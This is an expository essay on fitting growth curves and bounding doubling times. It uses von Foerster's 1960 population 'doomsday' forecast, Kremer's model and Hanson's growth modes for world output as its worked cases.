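# Forecasting the next growth mode: fitting growth curves and bounding doubling times

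## Growth curves, doubling times and how they are fitted

Growth in the world economy sped up markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with the agricultural and then the industrial revolution, and hardly anyone saw either change coming, as Roodman points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Gross world product, or "world output" for short, is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its earliest doublings may have taken millennia, while the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Since 1960, a small number of researchers have fitted curves to world population, world output, technology prices and, lately, the performance of AI systems, and extended those curves to try to predict when growth will next speed up and how fast it will then be.

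The arithmetic of such a forecast is easy, but the forecast also needs a reasonably reliable record of past levels, a curve of the right shape, values for the curve's constants with a fair range around each, and some reason to think that the process behind the curve will continue.

Many of these forecasts concern a takeoff, a shift to growth much faster than today's. The speed of a takeoff is the doubling time the economy finally reaches, and its suddenness is how little time the economy spends at the growth rates in between. An economy that went from doubling every twenty years to doubling every month, with a four-year doubling and then a one-year doubling in between, would have had a fast takeoff but not a very sudden one.

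### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its present level. At a constant continuous growth rate g, a quantity grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years, so its doubling time is (ln 2)/g, or about 0.693/g. At 5% a year, the doubling time is 13.9 years. If growth compounds once a year, it is 14.2 years, and the rule of thumb, 70 divided by the percentage, gives 14. These differences don't affect anything below.

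Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so every doubling takes as long as the one before. On ordinary axes, the curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step multiplies the level by the same factor, it is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

In superexponential growth the rate itself rises. The form that most of this literature uses makes the growth rate depend on the level:

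growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the level, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B, the scale exponent, sets how strongly y affects its own growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as y rises. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and y reaches infinity at a finite date.

That last property sounds like a mistake, but it follows from counting doublings. When the level doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^B, and the same holds at every corresponding point of the next doubling. So each doubling takes 2^(−B) of the time of the last. Let B be 1 and let the first doubling take 1,000 years. The next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the eleventh takes just under one year. All the doublings there could ever be fit into 2,000 years, because 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on adds up to 2,000. With B at 0.5 each doubling takes 71% of the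 time of the last, and the eleventh still takes 31 years, but the sum remains finite, at about 3,400 years. Solving the equation gives the same result in one line:

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the date and T is the date of the blow-up. No physical quantity becomes infinite, of course, so a hyperbolic curve can describe at most a stretch of history.

Hyperbolic and exponential curves look much alike on ordinary axes. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the exponential curve is straight and the hyperbolic curve still bends upward. The hyperbolic curve becomes straight if both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows the years left until T. Roodman plots world output since ancient times this way, and the two great revolutions appear as only small deviations from the line. However, this plot requires choosing T in advance, and it gives the last few decades as much space as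 whole millennia before them.

The logistic curve is S-shaped. Its growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). The yearly increase peaks at half the ceiling, which is the curve's inflection point, and then shrinks. On a logarithmic axis, the curve starts out nearly straight and then flattens.

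Growth can also be plotted as the growth rate against the level, leaving time out, which is less familiar but often more useful. Exponential growth appears as a flat line, hyperbolic growth as a rising line, and logistic growth as a line that falls to zero at the ceiling.

### Fitting a curve to a record

The simplest method is least squares on the logarithm of the level, which finds the curve that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the logged observations. For an exponential, this is ordinary straight-line regression, and the slope is the growth rate. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who started this literature in 1960 with a hyperbolic curve for world population, probably used a similar method. In Roodman's reconstruction, they chose the blow-up date somewhat informally, which left only a straight line in logarithms to fit.

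The method treats each observation as the true curve plus an error. It assumes that the errors are about the same size in percentage terms throughout and that they are independent of each other. The first assumption is often reasonable, but the second is hard to believe for a population or an economy. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, which then stayed low for generations, so a single shock produced a long run of errors on the same side of any smooth curve.

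Measuring squared errors in logarithms rather than raw numbers can change which growth curve fits best. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and concluded that they grow exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, but minimised squared errors in the raw horizons. A ten-minute error then counts the same whether a model's horizon is one minute or three hours, so the few newest models determine the fit. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's line, and its inflection point fell in June 2025, before the paper was written.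 But METR had fitted its line to minimise proportional errors, so it was likely to have the larger error on raw numbers. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

Regressing growth rates on levels estimates the growth equation directly. The growth rate between each observation and the next is regressed on the level at the start of the interval. The economist Kremer (1993) did this for world population, with 37 observations reaching back a million years. The error assumption is more believable here, because each period gets an independent shock to growth and starts from the level where the last one ended. A plague can therefore lower the level permanently without distorting every later data point.

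It has troubles of its own. An average growth rate over a thousand years is much less noisy than one over ten, so the intervals need different weights. And the level enters the regression twice. If historians put the population of some early date too low, growth from that date looks too fast, and a low level seems to go with high growth. Random errors of this kind therefore push the estimate of B down, against the hyperbolic curve, which Kremer counted in favour of the positive result. (Errors that lean one way because of what the historians believed about growth are another matter.)

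Kremer's estimate of the exponent B depends on how the intervals are weighted and on whether the last two observations, which may reflect the modern fall in birth rates, are included. Dropping them raises the estimate from 1.03 to 1.22 when longer intervals are weighted more heavily, but lowers it from 1.43 to 0.91 when the weights are equal. Kremer rightly advised treating these figures with skepticism. Over ten doublings, the gap between 0.91 and 1.43 changes the final doubling time by a factor of about 37.

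Maximum likelihood for a process with random shocks is the most demanding of the methods. One writes down a complete rule for how the quantity moves, including the shocks, then calculates how probable each observation is given the one before it and picks the constants that make the whole record most probable. This treats shocks consistently across gaps of any length, because the likelihood accounts for how a shock in one decade alters the level from which the next decade grows. Kremer's regression instead applies the same simple error term to a gap of ten years and to one of ten thousand. Maximum likelihood does, however, require assuming a definite form for the shocks. Roodman, who built such a model for world output, ran both methods on 10,000 simulated histories. The estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 with maximum likelihood and 0.136 with the regression. This is the best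 case for maximum likelihood, since the histories were generated by the process it assumes.

All three methods assume that some kind of error is independent from one observation to the next, so correlated errors can reveal a wrong curve. For example, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of hyperbolic data will lie below them at the start, above them for a long stretch in the middle, and below them again at the end. Neighbouring errors are then alike, or serially correlated. A standard measure of this, the Durbin–Watson statistic, is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls toward 0 as they become more alike. In Kremer's regressions on the full population record it was between 0.84 and 1.10, low enough to suggest that one smooth hyperbolic curve does not fully describe the data. Kremer suspected a break around 200 BC. Allowing for that break and another in 1970 raised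 the statistic to 1.73 for the years between them.

A low value means that the standard errors are probably too small, because thirty observations that move together contain less information than thirty independent ones. It does not identify the right curve, and it is weaker evidence against the fitted curve in a fit to levels, where lasting shocks produce serial correlation even around a correct curve.

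### Bounding a doubling time

Suppose a regression gives a growth rate of 5% a year with a 95% interval of 3% to 7%. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, so one divides by each end of the interval in turn:

- at 7%, 0.693 / 0.07 = 9.9 years
- at 5%, 0.693 / 0.05 = 13.9 years
- at 3%, 0.693 / 0.03 = 23.1 years

The interval for the rate is symmetrical, but the interval for the doubling time reaches 4 years below the estimate and more than 9 above. Such asymmetry is routine in biology. *Therapeutic Vaccination of Hematopoietic Cell Transplantation Recipients Improves Protective CD8 T-Cell Immunotherapy*, for instance, takes the limits for a virus's doubling time directly from the limits of the regression slope. One of the models of the 2009 pandemic in *The role of different social contexts in shaping influenza transmission* has a doubling time of 7.6 days with a 95% interval from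 4.3 to 13.6, which is about 3 days below the estimate and 6 above.

The interval for the doubling time becomes more lopsided as the growth rate becomes less certain. If the interval for the rate widens to between −1% and 11%, the doubling time has a lower bound of 6.3 years but no upper bound, because the data are compatible with zero growth, at which the quantity never doubles. A program that doesn't check for this will divide by −1% and report a meaningless bound of −69 years.

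Averaging doubling times can mislead for the same reason. Growth rates of 3% and 7% average 5%, which gives a doubling time of 13.9 years, but the two doubling times average 16.5 years. Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues warn in *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level* that doubling times misstate the average growth of tumours when the rates are very uncertain. It is safer to do the statistics on growth rates and convert to doubling times at the end.

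If the growth rate is changing, the doubling time changes too, so there is a sequence of doubling times to bound. *GrowthPredict*, a toolbox for fitting epidemic curves, does this by bootstrapping. It refits the curve to many randomly regenerated versions of the data, calculates the sequence of doubling times from each refit, and uses the spread across refits to bound them.

### Noise, parameter uncertainty and the wrong curve

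An interval like the one above covers only part of the possible error in a forecast. It leaves out noise, the scatter of single observations around even a perfect curve, which can come from bad harvests, wars or faulty censuses. A prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next observation with a stated probability, has to allow for noise and so is wider than the interval for the curve.

Then there is uncertainty in the parameters. The interval from 3% to 7% expresses this, and it compounds with distance: after fifty years a quantity growing at 7% is 2.7 times as large as one growing at 5%. More data narrow it. (For technology prices, researchers have worked out and tested a rule for how quickly forecast error grows.)

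Choosing the wrong curve is worse, because the usual interval assumes the curve is correct and so leaves out this error. Suppose we know that today's growth rate is exactly 5% a year. If growth is exponential, the next doubling takes 13.9 years. If it is hyperbolic with B equal to 1, the rate rises as the quantity grows, and the doubling takes 10 years. If it is logistic and the quantity is at a quarter of its ceiling, the doubling takes 16.5 years, but if the quantity has passed half its ceiling, it will never double again.

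*Differences in predictions of ODE models of tumor growth* (Murphy, Jaafari and Dobrovolny, 2016) fitted seven common growth curves to seven measurements of a human tumour growing in mice over 65 days. All seven fitted reasonably well, but the doubling times they implied ranged from about 2 to about 26 days. Part of that spread comes from defining the doubling time by each curve's growth rate when the tumour is vanishingly small, where there are no data. The curves largely agreed over the measured period. Forecasters also rely on the part of a curve that has no data, in their case the part after the last measurement.

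Murphy and colleagues checked curves fitted to the first half of the measurements against the seven later ones. The best predictions came from a curve in which only the cells near the tumour's surface divide, and they think it predicted best because that is roughly how such a tumour grows. It did better than the curve with the smallest errors on the first half, and better than the exponential, which had the best score on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Knowing something about the mechanism would have been more useful for choosing a curve than any measure of fit.

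### Early data and the ceiling

It is easy to mistake the start of a logistic curve for an exponential, and this is the mistake that matters most for forecasts of fast growth. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, starting at 10 and at first doubling about once a year. Someone measures it from year 0 to year 4, with errors of about 1%, and fits an exponential by least squares on the logarithms. The best fit doubles every 1.05 years.

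| Year | Recorded | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 140.7 | 139.1 | 142.4 |
| 6 | | 393 | 532 |
| 8 | | 721 | 1,990 |
| 10 | | 912 | 7,440 |

The exponential and logistic curves both pass within 1.2% of every recorded value, but by year 10 they differ by a factor of eight. The logistic's growth rate has already dropped by about 13% by year 4, but the exponential fit compensates with a slightly longer doubling time. Two more years of data would distinguish the curves, but the slowdown becomes obvious during those years anyway. Shorter records make it even harder to identify the type of growth. Over a short enough period, even exponential growth looks like a straight line, as the synthetic data in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification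 using information geometry* (2021) illustrate.

Sandberg and colleagues explain that early observations allow a precise estimate of k, the initial growth rate, but contain almost no information about L, the ceiling. Observations after the inflection point are informative about L instead. They also construct an extreme case, a curve that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many error-free measurements below that point would not reveal the ceiling.

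Fitting a logistic curve from the start does not solve the problem, because the fitted ceiling tends to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 simulations, each with five noisy observations from the lower part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. In practice, early estimates drift toward twice the current level. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure permits, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. The tumour data also show this bias. The logistic fit to the first seven measurements gave a maximum size of about 2,000 cubic millimetres, while the fit to all fourteen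 gave about 7,000. Oil forecasts erred in the same direction. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak for decades while production rose.

Knowledge from outside the series helps to constrain the ceiling, L. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so the population size caps L before any curve is fitted. World output has no comparable known limit. Physical limits must stop a hyperbolic curve somewhere short of infinity, but data from the period when growth was still accelerating contain as little information about where as the first four years in the table do about the ceiling of 1,000.

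## World population and the forecast of doomsday in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began this literature with *Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. They fitted a hyperbola to about 2,000 years of world population estimates and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. The date has passed, so this is one of the few forecasts of its kind with a final result.

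### Why cooperation might speed up growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the result is a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can only compete. Creatures that communicate, they argued, can also form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More members make a stronger player, so hazards do less damage and living conditions improve. They offered the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs that humans were doing this. They had no measurement of the effect, and tentatively assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of the population N:

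growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

This is the growth equation from the previous section, with 1/k as the scale exponent B. As Roodman points out, exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two populations that each grow at 1% a year still grow at 1% when counted as one. Under the hyperbolic equation, a merged population grows faster than its parts did, so anyone who believes the equation has to explain how people help each other.

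Solving it gives N = K / τ^k, where τ is the number of years left before the blow-up. Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 population estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, after dropping those that seemed to be copied from one another. Least squares then gave three constants:

- the blow-up date, 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes the scale exponent B about 1.01
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11, which is the population one year before the end, or 179 billion people

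The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%.

The choice of day was a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

### The forecast in doublings

With k close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. (The article prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.503.) In November 1960, 66 years remained, so the population should have doubled in 33 years, by late 1993. The next doubling should have taken 16 or 17 years, ending in 2010, and the one after that about eight years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the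 end of 2025.

The world had about 3 billion people in 1960 and reached 6 billion in October 1999, according to the milestones in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. So the first doubling took 39 years instead of 33. The curve was slightly below the actual population in 1960 and reached 6 billion at the start of 1996, so the population reached that level less than four years after the curve did.

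That is a good forecast for four decades ahead. But the second doubling has not happened and probably won't. It would bring the population to 12 billion. According to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026), the UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink. On 13 November 2026 the population was somewhat above 8 billion, a level the curve had passed in 2003.

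Most accounts date the forecast's failure to the early 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts it at around 1993, halfway to doomsday. The curve's growth rates diverged from the actual rates much earlier. The table compares Johansen and Sornette's milestones with the 1960 curve, and the last two columns give average yearly growth since the row above.

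| Year | Recorded population (billions) | 1960 curve (billions) | Recorded growth | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970 and then declined, while the hyperbola required it to keep rising. But the population had been growing faster than the curve until then, and by 1974 it was 12% above the forecast. That gap took about twenty years to close. Someone who checked only the size of the population in 1987 would have found it still above the forecast, and might have concluded that doomsday would come earlier than predicted. A plot of the growth rate against population size would have shown the rate falling as the population grew.

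### Falling fertility

Death rates were falling in 1960 and went on falling, so the change came from births. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). Fertility has generally fallen as incomes and schooling rose, starting in rich countries. Income is probably no longer the whole explanation. A paper published in August 2026 by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author finds that fertility is now also falling quickly among poorer and less educated people, including in sub-Saharan Africa. Their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (*新研究*, 2026). They think fertility may already have dropped below the level that replaces each generation, whereas the UN expects this around 2050. Demographers still disagree by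 more than two decades about the date of this threshold, even with far better data than von Foerster had in 1960.

Cohen objects that von Foerster's 1960 forecast didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but less fair to the article, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to hold the population steady. That would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value and the average family to slightly more than two children. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method. Birth rates have since fallen by about half, in most of the world without taxes on large families.

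Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster told him the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. It was meant partly to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system will never change its behaviour. This account is surely at least partly right, since the forecast date was von Foerster's birthday. But it is a friend's memory of a conversation, and the original doomsday article also states "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, as it had for over a hundred, which reads like a forecast of at least the mechanism.

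### Kremer's explanation and his test

Von Foerster and colleagues took their exponent from the data. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, whose regressions the previous section described, supplied a reason for it to be 1. Johansen and Sornette set out the simplest version of the model, which has three assumptions. Output per person stays at a fixed subsistence level, because any surplus feeds more children. Output depends on technology A and population L:

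output = constant × (A × L)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

And technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, since more people have more ideas and everyone can use them:

growth rate of A = b × L

If the population doubles while technology stays the same, output less than doubles, so output per person drops below subsistence. Technology therefore determines how many people can live. Setting output per person to its fixed level and solving for L shows that L is proportional to A^((1−α)/α). With α at one third, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more people. The growth rate of the population is then (1−α)/α times the growth rate of technology, and so it is proportional to L:

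growth rate of L = ((1−α)/α) × b × L

That is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer's regressions roughly agreed with this, with exponents on either side of 1. He also had evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of one long curve. The populations of Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had no contact with each other for thousands of years. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest in the largest of these populations and slowest in the smallest, and it did. These are only four cases, and the places differed in more than population. Still, this is a better test than fitting the long curve, because many causes could produce a smooth curve through uncertain ancient figures.

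The model also makes it easier to see what went wrong after 1970. It has two links, from people to technology and from technology back to people, and the second depends on income staying at subsistence. Once better technology made people richer and they responded by having fewer children, the loop broke, even if a larger population still had more ideas. (This is one reason why Roodman and others have fitted hyperbolas to world output instead.)

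### Moving the date to 2052

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise in 2001 with UN figures for the years 0 to 1998. They first fitted a plain hyperbola with the blow-up date free and found that many dates fitted almost equally well. Curves with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 were all acceptable. Later dates matched recent decades better but the early centuries worse. Their best plain fit put the blow-up in 2078, with k at about 1.9 instead of 0.99.

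Like the logistic fit to AI time horizons, that fit minimised errors in the raw numbers, so the early figures had little effect on it. Its constants imply roughly 10 million people in year 0, while the usual estimate is about 300 million. Even for recent years it overstated growth, with the curve rising about 2.2% a year from 1987 to 1999 while the real population grew 1.5% a year.

Johansen and Sornette then added waves to the curve, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before, so that they crowd together as the blow-up approaches. Physicists find such patterns in materials about to break, for example. The waves added three constants and cut the typical error by a factor of about four. The best fit now put the blow-up in 2056, though a second solution put it in 2079. To test how stable the date was, they refitted the curve to eight versions of the data, leaving out up to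 three observations at either end or adding the October 1999 figure of 6 billion. Seven of the fits agreed, and from these they estimated a critical date of 2052 ± 10 years.

They also fitted 210 years of the Dow Jones share index and got a date of 2053. They considered the agreement remarkable, but it is less remarkable given that most of these fits had implausible constants and they kept only five.

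Johansen and Sornette interpreted the critical date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a prediction of infinite population, and they allowed that the change might already have begun. This makes their forecast hard to falsify. For example, if the population peaks in 2056, someone could count that as a success, even though the fitted curve rises towards infinity in the same decade.

### What the margins of error left out

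The number of years is the wrong measure of how far a forecast extrapolates a hyperbola. Von Foerster and colleagues were reassured that their data covered almost two thousand years and doomsday lay only 4% beyond the last observation. But the curve had doubled only about five times between year 0 and 1958, and it had to double infinitely many more times before doomsday.

They also described what earlier rulers could have predicted with the same equation and the data of their day. Charlemagne would have had the date right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Much of this improvement comes from the shrinking time left. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors were each about a quarter of the time remaining, and Napoleon's about a seventh. All three calculations assume that the population follows a hyperbola, and test only how well the data locate its end.

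The ± 5.5 years and the 7% deviation also rest on that assumption, and the deviation depends on which old population estimates the authors chose as well. Their curve gives 95 million people in year 0, less than a third of the 300 million that Johansen and Sornette cite, but ancient population figures are so uncertain that neither number is absurd. Neither the margin nor the deviation allows for a change in how people decide to have children. The article's subtitle included the condition "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", but gave no probability for it.

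The world totals would have given little sign that the growth pattern was about to end. If we know only that a pattern has lasted for 100 generations, the standard rule (Laplace's rule of succession) gives it about a 3% chance of ending within the next three. This one began to end ten years after the forecast. Data for individual countries would have been more informative. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States, long among the most technologically advanced countries, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. A good part of that fall came before 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues deliberately used world totals to smooth out local fluctuations and migration, but this also hid the countries where the feedback loop between technology and population was already failing.

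Johansen and Sornette's margin of ± 10 years has an even narrower meaning, since it is the spread among seven overlapping versions of one series. They left out an eighth version, which disagreed with the others. That version stopped in 1970 and was the only one to end before the slowdown, so it was the closest they had to a real test of forecasting.

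## Hanson's growth modes and the doubling time of the next one

World output can keep accelerating after families get smaller, so forecasts based on it avoid the problem that ended the population forecasts. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Coefficient Giving, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson was the first to study output over such a long stretch of history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) replaces the single accelerating curve with a few long periods of exponential growth, which Hanson called growth modes. Output doubles much faster in each mode than in the one before. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, the size of the earlier speedups gives an estimate of the next doubling time. Hanson's best-known estimate is about two weeks.

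Hanson kept revising the paper until October 2000. The fitted values below come from the revision of May 2000.

### Fifty-four points over two million years

Most of the data come from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998), which multiplies Kremer's population figures by income per person. The incomes from 1820 on come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. De Long inferred earlier incomes from population growth, so for most of history the output series is a population series with a small correction for income. Between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew about one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long used this relation to estimate income in earlier periods, with slower population growth implying lower income. The estimate for the year 1000 is $494 per person in 1990 prices.

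De Long also made an allowance for new goods. About three quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income since then by a further factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. Over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century with the allowance and 19-fold without it. Hanson used the estimates that include the allowance.

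Hanson replaced forty-year-old guesses for dates before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates. The first, which rests on genetic evidence, is 10,000 people two million years ago. The second is half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he entered at 750,000 BC. That brought the series to 54 points. These two points and De Long's 4 million people in 10,000 BC cover more than 99% of the time span, while sixteen of De Long's dates fall between 1900 and 2000.

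Whether hunting looks like a single mode depends on the date of the middle point. With the point at 750,000 BC, the doubling time is nearly constant, at about 220,000 years before that date and 250,000 after. With the point at 500,000 BC, it would be 270,000 years before and 160,000 after, which looks more like acceleration.

Hanson added one earlier mode from outside economics. Over the last 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years, about 16 times in all.

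### Two curves through the same points

Hanson's simpler model is a sum of four exponentials:

output = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + A₄e^(g₄t)

All four terms grow throughout. The faster a term grows, the smaller it starts, so each in turn becomes the largest and sets the growth rate of the total. Hanson could find a natural meaning for every term except the one that doubles every 58 years, which seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry took longer than a plain sum of two terms allows.

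The other model has three exponentials and a more flexible way of joining them, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. Economists use it to combine two things that may replace or support each other. For an old mode x and a new mode y it is:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a sets how abrupt the transition is. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is very large, output follows whichever mode is larger, and the growth rate jumps instantly. As a approaches zero, the transition takes longer and longer. Hanson applied the formula twice, first to join hunting to farming and then to join the result to industry.

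Both models have eight constants, which Hanson fitted by least squares on the logarithms. In the table, a speed-up of 7 means the doubling time halved seven times, so it fell by a factor of 128. The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains.

| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up | Doublings of output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 7.2 | 8.7 | |
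| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 | |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 | |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | over 6.3 | |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The surprising entry is the 6.3 years for industry, since the world economy has never grown that fast. It follows from the very low power. Under the CES formula the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates:

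growth rate = (1 − w) × g_old + w × g_new, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight w rises along a logistic curve. When the new mode is far faster than the old one, w takes about 6.34/a doublings of the new mode to go from 10% to 90%. For the transition to farming, a is 2.4, so the rise takes 2.6 farming doublings, or about 2,400 years. For the transition to industry, a is 0.094, so it takes 67 industrial doublings, or about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. In 2020 the weight is one half, and growth has reached only half its final rate. In this model, then, twentieth-century growth is the middle of a very slow transition.

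Hanson explained the two powers by how much the old and new modes competed. Farming and hunting need the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better tools, so the two supported each other and the change to industry was gradual.

This reading should not be taken too literally, because when x and y are equal, the formula makes total output 2^(1/a) times either of them, which for industry is about 1,600 times. The economy of 2020 therefore can't be divided into equal farming and industrial parts that add up to the whole. The programmer Hal Finney asked whether the late crossover meant that agriculture still produced more than industry, and Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, promised to look into it. The paper's later answer was that much of the economy outside farming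 must belong to the "old" mode.

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES model. These figures are probably mean squared errors in logarithms, since they can hardly be ordinary percentage errors. In De Long's series, output fell by 19% between 1100 and 1300, while a curve that doubles every 860 years rises by 17%, so the curve must miss at least one of the two points by about 20%. It misses many other medieval points by as much. If the figures are mean squared errors, 0.018 corresponds to a typical miss of about 13%, which is still a respectable fit but less impressive than 1.8% suggests. A hyperbola, which has fewer constants, had an error of 10% on the same measure and gave infinite output in 2004.

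Hanson's CES model fits the data only slightly better than his sum model, with a total squared error 8.5% smaller. If the 54 errors were independent, that would make the CES model about eleven times as likely as the sum. But Hanson observed that the errors come in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring errors are alike and the real advantage is much smaller. Hanson called both fits "eyeball-pleasing". Roodman, commenting on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, complained that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never dealt systematically with how to measure the quality of a fit.

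### From four years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that each speed-up is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution. The past speed-ups are then samples of what the next one might be, and dividing the current doubling time by each of them gives a set of possible next doubling times:

- in the sum, 15 years becomes 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years
- in the CES model, 6.3 years becomes 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks

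Hanson preferred the CES model and remarked on how precise its estimate was. Yet the two curves fit the past almost equally well, and their forecasts range from nine days to four years. The CES estimate is precise because he explained the slow start of industry with a low power rather than an extra mode. This replaces two small speed-ups, 3.9 and 1.9, with a single one of 7.2, which is close to the others.

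The published headline estimate moved in the same direction. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) predicted a next doubling time "between one month and four years", to arrive within about fifty years. That is close to the range from the sum. By March 2000, the abstract in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) gave "weeks, not years", within a century. A revised abstract of April 2000 called this a "fantastic and radical prediction". Hanson's October 2000 abstract gave "days, not years", but said the data only "weakly" suggested it. The change from weeks to days was mostly one of wording. According to Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, the October text still gave a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less, and the May estimates of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks equal 9 to 16 days. The change from years to weeks was real, but it came from using a different curve,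 not from anything that happened in the economy.

Hanson kept adjusting the numbers. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) gave a doubling time of seven to sixteen days. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double every week to month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years would give roughly a week to a month, but the article never mentions that figure.

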